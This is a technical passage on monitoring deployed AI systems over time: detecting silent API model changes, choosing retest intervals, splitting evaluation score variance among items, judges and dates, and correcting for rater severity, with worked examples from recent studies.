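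At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year with log-probability tracking and $146 with Model Equality Testing. To compare accuracy, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding noise. They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a changed model gets a higher distance than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915 and Model Equality Testing 0.670, and tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It was less reliable at detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small add-on to the weights, and that changes the model much less. Tracking can also miss a change that doesn't affect the first token, such as a setting that makes answers end sooner.

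The main obstacle is access. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. Access can also disappear. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which rules out the one-token request there.

In more than four months of hourly monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Their threshold was strict, so they probably missed smaller changes. Their method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware, and when they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

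### Tracking near-ties

Border Input tracking (B3IT) also needs only one token per request, but no log-probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two tokens are tied, or almost tied, as the model's first choice. If the first token's score exceeds the second's by g, a model running at temperature T picks the first over the second with probability

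1/(1 + e^(−g/T)).

At an exact tie, g is 0 and the probability is one half. If T is 0.001 and an update moves g to just 0.01, the probability jumps to 0.99995. The same update would have no visible effect on a prompt where one token was already ahead by 5. Rounding and server noise make exact ties common in practice, although in theory they should almost never occur.

The method has three steps:

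1. Send many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature, and keep those that produce more than one answer.
2. Send up to five of these prompts 50 times each, and record how often each answer appears.
3. At every later check, send each prompt three times and compare the frequencies with the recorded ones.

Three answers is a small sample: an unchanged model that is equally likely to give either of two tokens will give the same token all three times in a quarter of checks. Averaging over five prompts reduces this noise. For live endpoints, the researchers also counted a change only if the distance stayed below a threshold for at least four days and then stayed above it for at least four more.

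B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 on altered open models, at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. The closest earlier method that uses only text cost $67 to reach 0.88. Daily checks of 53 live endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them, showing that the provider had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion.

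B3IT does not work on every endpoint. The researchers searched 131 endpoints and found usable prompts on 78% of them, sometimes only by paying for extra reasoning tokens. Two endpoints hid the model's reasoning, including the first token. The near-ties are also specific to one model, so after a real change the evaluator may have to search for new ones.

All three methods are weaker against a provider that wants to hide a change. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, point out that a provider could recognise unusual test prompts and send them to the original model, or mix answers from two models. Their test uses ordinary user prompts, each sent once, and ranks the provider's answer among many answers from a trusted local copy of the model. If the models match, the ranks spread evenly. The evaluator must run the local copy, so the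 test suits models with published weights.

### From an alarm to a safety question

An alarm shows that the outputs have changed, but the change may have nothing to do with safety. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) monitored endpoints by sending 800 short requests every few hours and comparing the answers with a baseline. In December 2025 their system flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. At another provider, DeepInfra, nearly every check of one model in November 2025 raised an alarm. A team that ran its full safety test after each alarm would have been testing several times a day.

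The size of the distance is only a rough guide to how much a difference matters. When Gao and colleagues compared providers on programming problems, distance explained about 39% of the variation in the gaps between their accuracy scores. Some pairs of models produced very different text but were almost equally bad at the task.

A team can get closer to the safety question by testing for a change in scored behaviour. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, give each prompt to the baseline model and the current one, and score both answers from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. The test works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1, and a small neural network trained on the earlier scores bets that the two models differ in a particular way. After each prompt, the stake changes by the factor

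(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/e^ε,

where b and b′ are the baseline and current scores, φ is the network's output and ε is the amount of change that the evaluator will tolerate. If the behaviour has changed by no more than ε, the expected stake never rises above 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. That guarantee holds however long the monitoring lasts. An ordinary test at the 5% level, repeated every hour for a year, would produce about 438 false alarms.

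Richter and colleagues tried the test with no tolerance on models whose safety training they had removed by fine-tuning. Within 2,000 prompts, it detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it gave false alarms on unchanged models less than 5% of the time. The evaluator has to choose in advance which behaviour to test, so a toxicity test will not show that an assistant has become more likely to explain how to pick a lock.

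### What a detector can miss

When these detectors raise no alarm, that is only weak evidence that behaviour on long tasks is unchanged. Most of them examine one token or a short passage, while an agent may take a hundred steps, use tools and read its own earlier output. Leshin and colleagues warn that small variations early in such a task can grow into large ones. Suppose an update lowers an agent's chance of getting each step right from 99.5% to 99%, and that the steps are independent. Its chance of completing 100 steps without an error falls from 61% to 37%. A team would need about 4,700 single steps from each version to detect the half-point difference per step with 80% power.

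A detector that sends fixed prompts to the bare model will also miss changes in the product around the model and in the people who use it.

Even a full evaluation can miss a decline if its checklist covers the wrong things. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an agent that conducts job interviews by voice and video. While a version was still in testing, a reviewer's average overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, yet the index built from the technical checklist barely changed. A team that watched only the index would have had little reason to look further.

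### Setting an interval

Because detectors miss things, a team also needs a date by which it will test again regardless. Zhang and Esposito derive one by balancing the cost of testing against the cost of acting on old results. Their formula uses three quantities:

- c is the cost of one batch, meaning one round of evaluation.
- q is the drift variance per week. If the system's latent value typically wanders by 0.1 standard deviations in a week, q is 0.1² = 0.01.
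- k is the loss per week for each unit of variance in the team's estimate of that value.

Just after a batch, the estimate has some remaining variance P₀, because the sample was finite. Each week without a new batch adds q. Over an interval of h weeks the variance climbs from P₀ to P₀ + qh, with an average of P₀ + qh/2. The average cost per week is therefore

c/h + k(P₀ + qh/2).

A longer interval spreads the cost of the batch over more weeks but lets more uncertainty build up. If batches are large enough that P₀ hardly depends on h, the minimum lies where the derivative with respect to h is zero:

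−c/h² + kq/2 = 0, which gives h = √(2c/(kq)).

If a batch costs $1,000, k is $5,000 and q is 0.01, the best interval is √(2,000/50) = √40, or 6.3 weeks. If q is four times larger, at 0.04, the best interval is √(2,000/200) = √10, or 3.2 weeks. Because of the square root, quadrupling the drift variance only doubles how often it is best to test.

The total cost is also fairly flat around the minimum. In the first case, the minimum is about $316 a week, split evenly between testing and added uncertainty. Testing every four weeks would bring the total to $350 a week, and testing every twelve weeks would bring it to $383. A team that believed q was 0.01 when it was 0.04 would test half as often as it should and pay about 25% more than necessary. A rough guess at q is good enough for setting the interval if the rest of the model fits.

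The loss weight k is harder to defend. The derivation assumes that the loss grows with the square of the error. That may suit a gradual decline in interview quality, but it is doubtful for a rare and very harmful safety failure. The value of k also depends on whether anyone will act on the result. Zhang and Esposito show that if the company cannot or will not change the system in response, an evaluation has no value for its operating decisions. They did not estimate k for the interviewing agent, so they do not recommend an interval for it.

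### How long a result stays informative

A related formula needs neither c nor k. Let D be the smallest change that the team cares about. Once the standard deviation of its estimate has grown to D, the team can no longer tell whether a change of that size has happened. Since the variance s weeks after a batch is P₀ + qs, this point comes at

s = (D² − P₀)/q.

For the interviewing agent, Zhang and Esposito set D at 0.20 standard deviations, the largest change they had seen around a software release. They estimated the movement that the company's change log did not explain at 0.086 standard deviations a week, so q is about 0.0074. Their published forecasts imply a P₀ of roughly 0.003. The result stays informative for

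(0.040 − 0.003)/0.0074 ≈ 5 weeks.

Because q is estimated from only 14 batches, the 95% interval runs from 1 to 21 weeks, so the team might need to retest almost at once or might be able to wait until the next season. The estimate also depends on D. At the same rate of drift, a team that cared only about changes of 0.40 standard deviations could wait about 21 weeks. The estimate should therefore not serve as a general retesting interval for AI evaluations.

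### When the system changes in steps

A more basic problem with the drift model is that the agent's scores did not drift smoothly. Most of the movement came in a few steps, two around software releases and one in late May, when no release was logged. When Zhang and Esposito modelled all of these steps as separate jumps, the estimated drift in the remaining weeks fell to zero, although the upper limit was still 0.151 standard deviations a week. The five-week estimate therefore depends largely on one unexplained step.

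Updates often change AI systems in sudden jumps. Suppose a system stays the same for months and then jumps by half a standard deviation, up or down, about once every 25 weeks. Its average drift variance is 0.5²/25 = 0.01 a week, the same as in the first worked example, so the formula again gives an interval of 6.3 weeks. But its results go out of date all at once. After 6.3 weeks there is a 78% chance that the system hasn't changed and the old result still holds. Otherwise the result has been wrong since the day of the update, typically by half a standard deviation. If the update comes the day after a batch, the team will rely on the wrong result for six weeks.

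Steps also make q hard to estimate. About a third of six-month records of this system would contain no jump. The estimate of q from such a record would be close to zero, so the formula would give a very long interval before the next test, even though a jump was likely soon.

Change detection works well in this case, because a large step is easy to detect and the team can test within days. A set interval covers slow drift and other changes the detector cannot detect, so a sensible schedule uses both. The company behind the invented assistant knows when it changes the model, the system prompt or a tool, and can run a batch after each important change. To catch changes on the provider's side, it can run a cheap detector daily. If the detector raises an alarm, the company can run a short scored safety test before paying for a full batch. If neither a known change nor an alarm leads to a full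 batch, the interval sets the latest date for the next one.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a similar ladder for regulation. A provider would log any change to a component such as a prompt or filter, and update its documentation when outputs drift past a threshold. It would repeat the full evaluation only when abilities or refusals shift substantially or a new dangerous ability appears. Abraham and Bucknall's thresholds are illustrative. They suggest rotating the tests or keeping some private, because a provider could learn to keep its scores steady on known test prompts while behaviour changed elsewhere.

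Using both triggers also changes which q to use in the interval formula. Zhang and Esposito recommend counting only movement that the change log does not explain, since evaluators can run a batch after each known release anyway. The same reasoning applies to changes that a detector catches. If the log and the detector together account for three quarters of a drift variance of 0.04, then 0.01 remains and the interval can grow from 3.2 to 6.3 weeks. Changes in long tasks or in the user population stay in q however sensitive the detector is, because short fixed prompts do not detect them.

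## Dividing score variation among prompts, judges, runs and dates

A team with the budget for 160 graded answers could have one judge model grade 160 different items on one day, four judges grade the same 40 items, or one judge grade 40 items on each of four dates. Generalizability theory helps the team choose. The team first estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each cause, then calculates how much error would remain under untried designs.

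Generalizability theory splits the single random error term of classical test theory into parts. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, credits the defining account to Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam's *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). Brennan's 2001 book covers the theory at length.

### Objects, facets and interactions

An investigator starts by naming the object of measurement, the thing whose differences the scores should measure. In education this is usually a student, and in AI evaluation it is often a system. Any other feature of the test that could vary, such as the items, judges or occasions, is a facet. AI models can also be part of a facet. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) had seven AI models and two people grade 120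 essays by 30 learners of Chinese. The students were the objects of measurement, and the AI models belonged to the rater facet.

The investigator also decides which conditions of a facet are acceptable. In *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (1992), Brennan imagines one investigator who accepts only college instructors with a doctorate in English as essay raters, and another who is interested in high school teachers. Results from the instructors' ratings may be of little use to the second investigator.

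Suppose one judge gives system A 80 points and system B 74, and a stricter judge gives A 76 and B 70. The stricter judge scores both systems 4 points lower, so the gap is still 6. If a third judge gives A 74 and B 76, that judge ranks B above A. Severity is a main effect of the judge, while a judge's tendency to favour particular systems is a system-by-judge interaction. When every judge scores both systems, only the interaction distorts the comparison.

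Each effect has a variance component, which is the variance it adds to a single score. A design with four factors (systems, items, judges and occasions) has 15 components: four for main effects, ten for interactions among two or three factors, and a residual that combines the four-way interaction with unexplained noise.

### An estimate first, then a design

The study that estimates the components is a G study (for "generalizability"). Ideally its design is crossed, which means that every judge scores every system on every item and occasion. The usual estimates come from analysis of variance. In the simplest case, several judges each score several systems once. The systems' averages will scatter a little even if the systems are equally good, so the investigator subtracts the scatter that noise would produce:

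system variance = (mean square for systems − residual mean square) / number of judges.

The mean square for systems is the number of judges times the variance of the systems' average scores. If the systems did not differ, this mean square would on average equal the residual mean square, and the estimated variance between systems would be close to zero.

A D study (for "decision") then predicts the error of a new design by dividing each component by the number of conditions that the final score averages over. Brennan illustrates this with data from a Californian science assessment, in which three raters scored each student on five practical tasks, such as testing lake water. The student-by-task component was 0.493, larger than the variance between students (0.298), which means that students who did well on one task often did badly on another. The student-by-rater component was zero, as raters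 ranked the students in much the same way on any one task.

Extra raters therefore added almost nothing. Ten tasks with one rater each would give a dependability of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, while five tasks with three raters each would give 0.70, even though the second design needs 15 scores per student and the first needs only 10. Under classical test theory, more scores should always be better.

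### What each kind of repetition reduces

For a system that nⱼ judges score on nᵢ items on nₒ occasions, the error variance in a crossed design is

σ²(si)/nᵢ + σ²(sj)/nⱼ + σ²(so)/nₒ + σ²(sij)/(nᵢnⱼ) + σ²(sio)/(nᵢnₒ) + σ²(sjo)/(nⱼnₒ) + σ²(e)/(nᵢnⱼnₒ).

The letters s, i, j and o stand for system, item, judge and occasion, so σ²(sj) is the system-by-judge component, and σ²(e) is the residual. The formula omits item difficulty and judge severity because it is for comparing systems tested under the same conditions.

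| More of | Terms that shrink | Terms that stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Every term that involves items | System-by-judge, system-by-occasion, system-by-judge-by-occasion |
| Judges | Every term that involves judges | System-by-item, system-by-occasion, system-by-item-by-occasion |
| Occasions | Every term that involves occasions | System-by-item, system-by-judge, system-by-item-by-judge |
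| Runs on the same day | Only the randomness in the system's answers | Everything else |

### A worked allocation

Suppose an evaluator scores systems from 0 to 100 on each item of a safety test, and a G study gives these invented variance components in squared points: system-by-item 100, system-by-judge 4, system-by-occasion 9 and residual 300. For simplicity, the residual includes all the smaller interactions, and the evaluator divides it by the total number of scores.

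| Design | Item term | Judge term | Occasion term | Residual term | Error variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 items, one judge, one occasion | 0.63 | 4 | 9 | 1.88 | 15.5 | 3.9 points |
| 1,600 items, one judge, one occasion | 0.06 | 4 | 9 | 0.19 | 13.25 | 3.6 points |
| 160 items over four judges and four occasions | 0.63 | 1 | 2.25 | 1.88 | 5.75 | 2.4 points |

The system-by-item component and the residual are by far the largest of the four, but with 160 items they together add only 2.5 squared points to the error variance. The judge and the date add 13 because the evaluator used only one of each. Using ten times as many items would barely reduce the standard error, and even with an unlimited number it would still be √13, or 3.6 points.

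In the third design, the evaluator pairs each of the four judges with each of the four dates and randomly assigns ten items to each of the 16 combinations. Every item gets one score, so the number of scores is the same as in the first design. Four judges on a single date would give a standard error of 3.5 points, and one judge on four dates would give 3.0, so adding dates reduces the error more here than adding judges. If every judge graded every item on every date, the evaluator would need 2,560 scores, and the standard error would still be at least 2.0.

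If two such systems are tested on the same combinations, the standard error of the difference between them is √2 times as large, which is 5.6 points for the first design and 3.4 for the third. Even the third design could not reliably detect a 4-point gap like the invented assistant's.

### The claim decides what counts as error

A company may want to know whether its assistant scores above 75, not whether it scores higher than a rival. Even a judge who is equally strict with every assistant can then lead the company to the wrong conclusion. For such claims, the evaluator also includes in the error the main effects of items, judges and occasions, and their interactions with one another. In Brennan's invented essay test, with three essay topics and two raters, this raises the standard error from 0.30 to 0.35.

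An investigator can also declare a facet fixed, meaning that any repeat of the test would use the same conditions. When Brennan treats the three essay topics as fixed, the reliability coefficient rises from 0.74 to 0.88 on the same data, because the student-by-topic variance now counts as real differences between students instead of error. The result then covers only those topics, as with a fixed list of test items.

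Reliability figures from a single occasion are too high for the same reason. Brennan points out that a correlation between raters who work on one occasion treats the occasion as fixed, whatever the investigator intended. Suppose the long-run scores of the systems in the worked example have a standard deviation of 6 points, or a variance of 36. With 160 items, one judge and one occasion, the reliability is 36/(36 + 15.5), or 0.70. The 15.5 includes 9 squared points of system-by-occasion variance. Data from one occasion cannot separate that variance from lasting differences between systems, so the estimated reliability would be (36 + 9)/(36 + 9 + 6.5), or 0.87.

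A team that wants to know whether its assistant has changed is looking for variation between dates. Brennan notes that the object of measurement need not be a person, and that evaluation studies often use whole classes. The team can likewise treat the assistant on each date as the object of measurement. Differences between dates then count as signal, while date-by-item interactions, date-by-judge interactions and randomness in the answers count as error.

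### Judge choice in a safety score

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated variance components for AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons. Four AI models each answered 36 test prompts, and Messing dropped three refusals, leaving 141 responses. Three judge models then classified each response as safe or unsafe, with five wordings of the grading prompt and eight runs of each combination.

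Messing wanted to measure the average score, which was about 94% safe. Differences between the judges' averages accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the overall average. Differences between items in the same hazard category added 20.8%, item-by-judge interactions 16.7%, and interactions between judge and grading prompt 12.4%. The wording of the grading prompt on its own contributed less than 0.5%, as did randomness between runs, which was large for a single response but almost disappeared in an average over so many scores.

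The three judge terms together made up 73% of the variance, and between 68% and 83% when Messing left out one judge at a time, so no single judge caused the result. But the estimate comes from only three judges, and another three could easily have produced a very different share.

Messing also compared the costs of possible designs. Using three judges and three grading prompts instead of one of each would cost nine times as much and cut the standard error by 49%. The full design, with five grading prompts, three judges and eight runs, would cost 120 times as much as the original and cut the error by only another 5%.

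The 43.8% mostly reflects how severely judges score, so it matters for a claim that 94% of responses are safe. It does not measure how often a new judge would change which of two systems looks safer, because severity cancels in that comparison. Messing acknowledges that the analysis has no system-by-judge term.

Collecting more items with one judge can make a result more misleading. Messing simulated this with 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of AI answers. The target was the average verdict of three judges using five grading prompts. When the sample grew to 2,000 comparisons, an ordinary 95% interval from one judge and one prompt contained the target only 78% of the time, because the interval had narrowed around that one judge's average verdict.

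### The ceiling with a single judge

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) treated the system as the object of measurement. The study covered 42 systems, built from 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Nine judge models graded each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The items came from three public benchmarks of open-ended questions (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and from a fourth set that Anand chose because systems' scores on it differed widely.

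Messing's formula includes variation between items in the error, so its object of measurement is better described as the benchmark's overall score than as the item, which is how Anand describes it. The two studies also measure different effects of judges. Anand's error formula leaves out judges' severity and includes the system-by-judge interaction, which Messing's lacks.

With one judge and an unlimited number of items, every error term vanishes except that interaction. Reliability then cannot rise above

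σ²(s) / (σ²(s) + σ²(sj)).

On MT-Bench this ceiling was 0.600 with all nine judges, well below the conventional target of 0.8. Three of the nine were an older model, a deliberately weak one and a second copy of another judge, and Anand included them to see their effect. With only the six current judges, the ceiling was 0.798 on MT-Bench and between 0.829 and 0.929 on the other sets.

The published figures also allow an estimate of how much judge choice contributes to error. For MT-Bench and all nine judges, the system-by-judge variance component is about 0.029. The total error variance is about 0.051 when one judge grades 30 items once, so judge choice accounts for about 57% of the error variance. If the judge graded all 80 MT-Bench items, the share would be about 78%.

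Anand calculates that a team with 30 items would need 25 of these judges to reach a reliability of 0.8 on MT-Bench. The number is so large partly because 30 items are too few. The target requires an error variance of at most 0.011, and the system-by-item term alone contributes 0.0095 at 30 items, which leaves almost no room for error from the judges. With 80 items and the same variance components, about five judges would be enough. Anand's advice to add judges before items is sound once a test has a reasonable number of items, but a very short test needs more of both.

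Changing the judges' task can take less effort than adding judges or items. When Anand replaced the general 0-to-5 instructions with MT-Bench's own, which use a 1-to-10 scale and supply some reference answers, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched material. The number of judges needed at 30 items fell from 18 to 3.

When four judges instead chose the better of two answers, the ceiling rose to 0.986, although that analysis covered only 11 systems and the 95% interval starts at 0.934. In this format, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so each pair needs grading in both orders to offset this bias.

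Neither Messing nor Anand sampled dates, so their results have no counterpart to the system-by-occasion component of 9 in the worked example. Studies of people have included such a component. A design proposed in the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) has five junior enlisted personnel perform tasks on two occasions, at two stations and in front of different observers. A similar study of AI could test several pinned versions on the same items on several dates, with several judges grading all the answers.

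### Averages and single runs

A reliability figure may refer to one run or to the average of several, and it is nearly always higher for the average. Let V be the variance of the real differences and N the variance of the noise between runs. A single run has a reliability of V/(V + N), and an average of four runs has a reliability of V/(V + N/4). If V and N are equal, the figures are 0.5 and 0.8. Both are correct, but 0.8 does not apply to someone who will see only one run.

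Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, had AI models infer callers' emotions, engagement and thinking styles from 552 segments of call-centre recordings, with four runs per segment. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, none of the 23 measures of cognitive style reached a reliability of 0.75 in a single run, but 20 did when averaged over four runs. An analyst who studies the calls afterwards can use the four-run average, but software that adapts to a caller during the conversation usually has only one run and so has the lower, single-run reliability.

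Such figures also go out of date when the judge model changes. In the same study, the average single-run reliability of the personalisation measures was 0.98 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.85 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average for four runs fell only from 0.99 to 0.95, so a team that looked only at the four-run figure would probably have missed the decline in single-run reliability.

There is a standard formula for predicting what averaging will do. If r is the reliability of one run, the reliability of an average of k runs is

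kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

The formula works when there is only one kind of repetition. In Brennan's essay example, it predicts that doubling the number of topics will raise reliability from 0.74 to 0.85. The actual figure is 0.82, because adding topics does not reduce the raters' disagreements over particular students. For the same reason, someone evaluating an AI system cannot use agreement between runs to predict how much adding judges would help.

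Error bars based only on repeated runs have a similar weakness. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents, reports intervals that cover only reruns of the same 89 tasks. By these intervals, four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models differ clearly. When Messing widened the intervals to cover the choice of tasks and harness (the software that runs the agent), they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

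Repeated runs may return copies of earlier responses instead of new ones. In Anand's study, 99.8% of the repeat gradings were at first exact copies, because a gateway between Anand and the judge models had stored the earlier responses. Anand noticed because the response identifiers matched. Had Anand missed this, the noise between runs would have appeared to be zero.

### Few systems and related models

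A G study needs many objects of measurement, and AI evaluators often have few. If a study includes four systems, the 95% interval for the variance between them runs from about a third of the estimate to 14 times it, even if the scores contain no error. With 42 systems, the interval still runs from about 0.7 to 1.6 times the estimate. Reliability coefficients depend on this variance, so Anand recommends instead reporting the smallest detectable difference, which does not depend on it.

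The problem is worse for a company with a single assistant, because it cannot tell a judge who is strict with every system from one who dislikes this assistant's style. It could estimate the variance components by testing a dozen other systems on the same items. Using estimates from a published study is cheaper, but the company would have to assume that its assistant resembles the systems in that study.

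Related systems provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Anand's 42 systems came from 14 models, and more than half of the system variance on MT-Bench came from differences between prompt configurations of the same model. When Anand treated the model, rather than the system, as the object of measurement, the nine-judge ceiling fell from 0.600 to 0.404.

Two versions of one assistant probably share many of the habits that particular judges like or dislike, and the effects of those habits on scores cancel when a team compares the versions. The error of that comparison could then be well below what Anand's components predict for two of the 42 systems. Anand found that all 17 MT-Bench improvements recovered from published papers were smaller than the smallest detectable difference. Some of those papers may have compared closely related systems, for which that threshold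 would be too high.

Judges' errors can be correlated too. Suppose judge error adds a variance of 4 squared points, and half of it comes from a bias that all the judges share. Averaging over four judges reduces this variance to 2 + 2/4, or 2.5, rather than the 1 that the formula gives. A G study can detect only disagreement among judges, so it would count the shared 2 squared points as real differences between systems. In Anand's data, answer length explained between 13% and 17% of the variance between systems on the public benchmarks, and some of that may reflect the judges' shared preference for long answers.

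In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) found strong signs of shared judgement among 16 language models that rated the teaching in transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons. The models' ratings agreed more with one another than with expert observers' ratings. Combining several models made the ratings agree even less with how much the pupils went on to learn.

Hardy and Kim also report that the choice of model and prompt reliably explained only 15% of the error in predicting pupils' progress. This figure probably exaggerates how much the models have in common, because they compared every model's rating of a lesson with the same measure of progress. A class with unusual progress would produce large errors for all the models, even if their ratings were unrelated. The agreement between the ratings is better evidence of how much the models have in common.

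### Conditions that nobody drew at random

The theory assumes that the investigator has drawn the items, judges and occasions at random from a much larger set. Brennan concedes that this is "seldom if ever literally true" but considers it a useful idealisation in most circumstances. The idealisation is often useful for test items, since a team can write a large pool and draw from it. It fits judge models less well, because a few companies make most of the strong ones and evaluators choose them for price, quality or convenience.

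Messing treats judges as fixed, on the grounds that evaluators choose them deliberately and usually don't want to generalise to all possible judges. This is reasonable for a company that will use the same three judges every time, but less so for a public claim that a system is safe, because readers will assume that another competent judge would agree. Messing's intervals still allow for new judges, which makes them too wide if the panel is fixed.

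The results can depend heavily on which conditions the investigator includes. Removing three judges raised Anand's ceiling for MT-Bench by almost 0.2. Messing found an even larger effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key, not a judge. With four wordings of the prompt, wording explained 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses broke off before giving an answer. Keeping that wording and marking those responses as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. Messing excluded it because it changed the task as well as the wording. That seems right, but an investigator has to make that decision before the calculation starts.

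### Drift that is a trend

The formula also assumes that occasions differ at random, so that high and low dates cancel out in the average. An AI system's scores may instead rise or fall steadily, or jump and stay at the new level. *Correlated effects in generalizability studies* shows with simulated data that estimates become biased when the effects of successive occasions are correlated.

Suppose an assistant loses one point a week and scores 78, 77, 76 and 75 in four weekly sessions. A G study would treat this decline as random variation with a variance of 1.67, and would give the average, 76.5, a standard error of √(1.67/4), or 0.65 points. If the decline continued, the assistant would score 62 thirteen weeks after the last session. The average would then be 14.5 points too high, an error over 20 times its stated standard error. More sessions in the same month would reduce the standard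 error without bringing the average closer to the current score.

Holding sessions too close together causes a related error. If an update affects behaviour for weeks, four tests on consecutive days will all measure the assistant in the same state. The estimated occasion component will be near zero, and the team will conclude that one date is enough. In Vasilyev's chatbot ratings, for example, sessions a day apart would have understated the differences between dates.

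Before averaging over dates, a team should plot the scores in order and check them against known updates. It should also have the same judges grade stored answers from every date in one batch, to rule out a change in how strictly they grade. If a trend remains, the team can fit a line through the scores and report its value on the latest date, though this estimate is less precise than an average. With four evenly spaced dates and a random variance of 9 squared points around the line, the occasion term for the latest date is 6.3, compared with 2.25 for the average in the worked example.

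## Telling a change in the raters from a change in the system

Suppose a system improves by 0.5 standard deviations between spring and summer. In spring one reviewer scored everything. By summer a second reviewer, who scores the same work 0.8 standard deviations lower, has taken over half of the cases. The average score rises by only

0.5 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.1.

A team that looked only at the averages would conclude that the system had hardly changed. The second reviewer's greater severity hid four fifths of the improvement. Comparing the averages does not cancel out this difference in severity, because the raters changed between the two dates.

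### Raters who overlap

The team can repair the comparison if both reviewers scored cases from the summer batch. For example, the first reviewer's summer scores might average 0.5 above the spring average, and the second's 0.3 below it. Both were scoring the same system in the same weeks, so the gap of 0.8 is a difference between the reviewers. Adding 0.8 to the second reviewer's scores brings the summer average to 0.5 above the spring average.

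With more batches and more raters, a regression does the same job:

score = level of the system in that batch − severity of the rater + noise.

The team sets one rater's severity to zero, which puts every batch on that rater's scale. It then reads the trend from the adjusted batch levels.

Telling a change in the raters from a change in the system requires raters whose periods of work overlap. If the first reviewer had left on the day the second arrived, a drop in scores could equally well have come from a worse system or a stricter reviewer. The safest arrangement is to have at least one rater score part of every batch. A chain of raters also works, with one covering March and April, the next April and May, and so on, but each link between successive raters adds error. Four links with independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.1, give a total standard error of 0.2.

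The method makes four assumptions. Within a batch, the team must assign cases without regard to difficulty, because a rater who gets the hard ones will look strict. The mix of cases must stay comparable from batch to batch, or easier cases will make the system look better. The rubric and the raters' reading of it must stay the same. Each rater's severity must also stay constant, so that a severity gap estimated in June still applies in August.

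### An interviewing agent and its reviewers

Zhang and Esposito used this design on Zara, the recruitment company micro1's interviewing agent, which was discussed under retesting intervals. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored recordings of 2,611 real interviews in 14 batches. They used a checklist with nine families of items, such as latency, speech pacing and conversation structure. The overall index was the average of the nine family scores.

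Reviewer A scored part of every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored roughly half of each batch. A third reviewer scored 47 recordings in a single batch. Reviewer B's index scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's in the same batches. Batch alone explained only 1.4% of the variance between recordings, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%, so the reviewer was a far better predictor of an interview's score than when the interview took place.

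The calculation worked out much as it did in the invented example. From 9 May, before B joined, to 10 August, the raw average rose by 0.13 standard deviations. B scored 43% of the August batch, which lowered the batch's average by 0.43 × 0.79, or 0.34. The adjusted rise was 0.48. Over the whole period, the raw trend was flat, at 0.002 standard deviations a month, while the adjusted trend was 0.102. After smoothing out noise between batches, Zhang and Esposito estimated the total improvement at 0.53, with a standard error of 0.07.

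Reviewer A's scores provide a simple check, because a trend in one person's scores needs no adjustment for severity. The trend in A's scores was 0.124 a month, slightly steeper than the adjusted trend.

The gap between the reviewers varied a good deal by type of item. B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A on latency but only 0.13 stricter on conversation structure, and the two largely agreed on whether the video had frozen. They disagreed most on judgements of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. But B was more lenient than A on critical failures, a separate flag for serious problems such as a dropped session, and raised it 2.2 percentage points less often in the same batches. If the company had added 0.79 to all of B's scores, latency would still have looked too bad and conversation structure too good, and engineers might have worked on the wrong problem.

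Severity was not quite constant either. In the nine batches that both reviewers scored, the gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90, a wider range than chance would easily explain. It was smallest on 1 June, when B scored about half of the recordings. Correcting for the average gap would put that batch about 0.13 too high on A's scale. That batch came just after the unexplained step in late May, so part of the step may come from the correction. The effect on the five-month trend is much smaller because the gap did not steadily widen or narrow.

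The share of interviews with a fault in conversation structure fell from 63% to 23%. This was the clearest improvement, and it hardly depends on the adjustment because the reviewers nearly agreed about these faults. It was also the only one of the nine trends to remain statistically significant after the strictest correction for multiple comparisons. Critical failures, by contrast, rose from 2.8% to 6.3% in early May before falling to 2.5% in August.

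### Support tickets as an outside check

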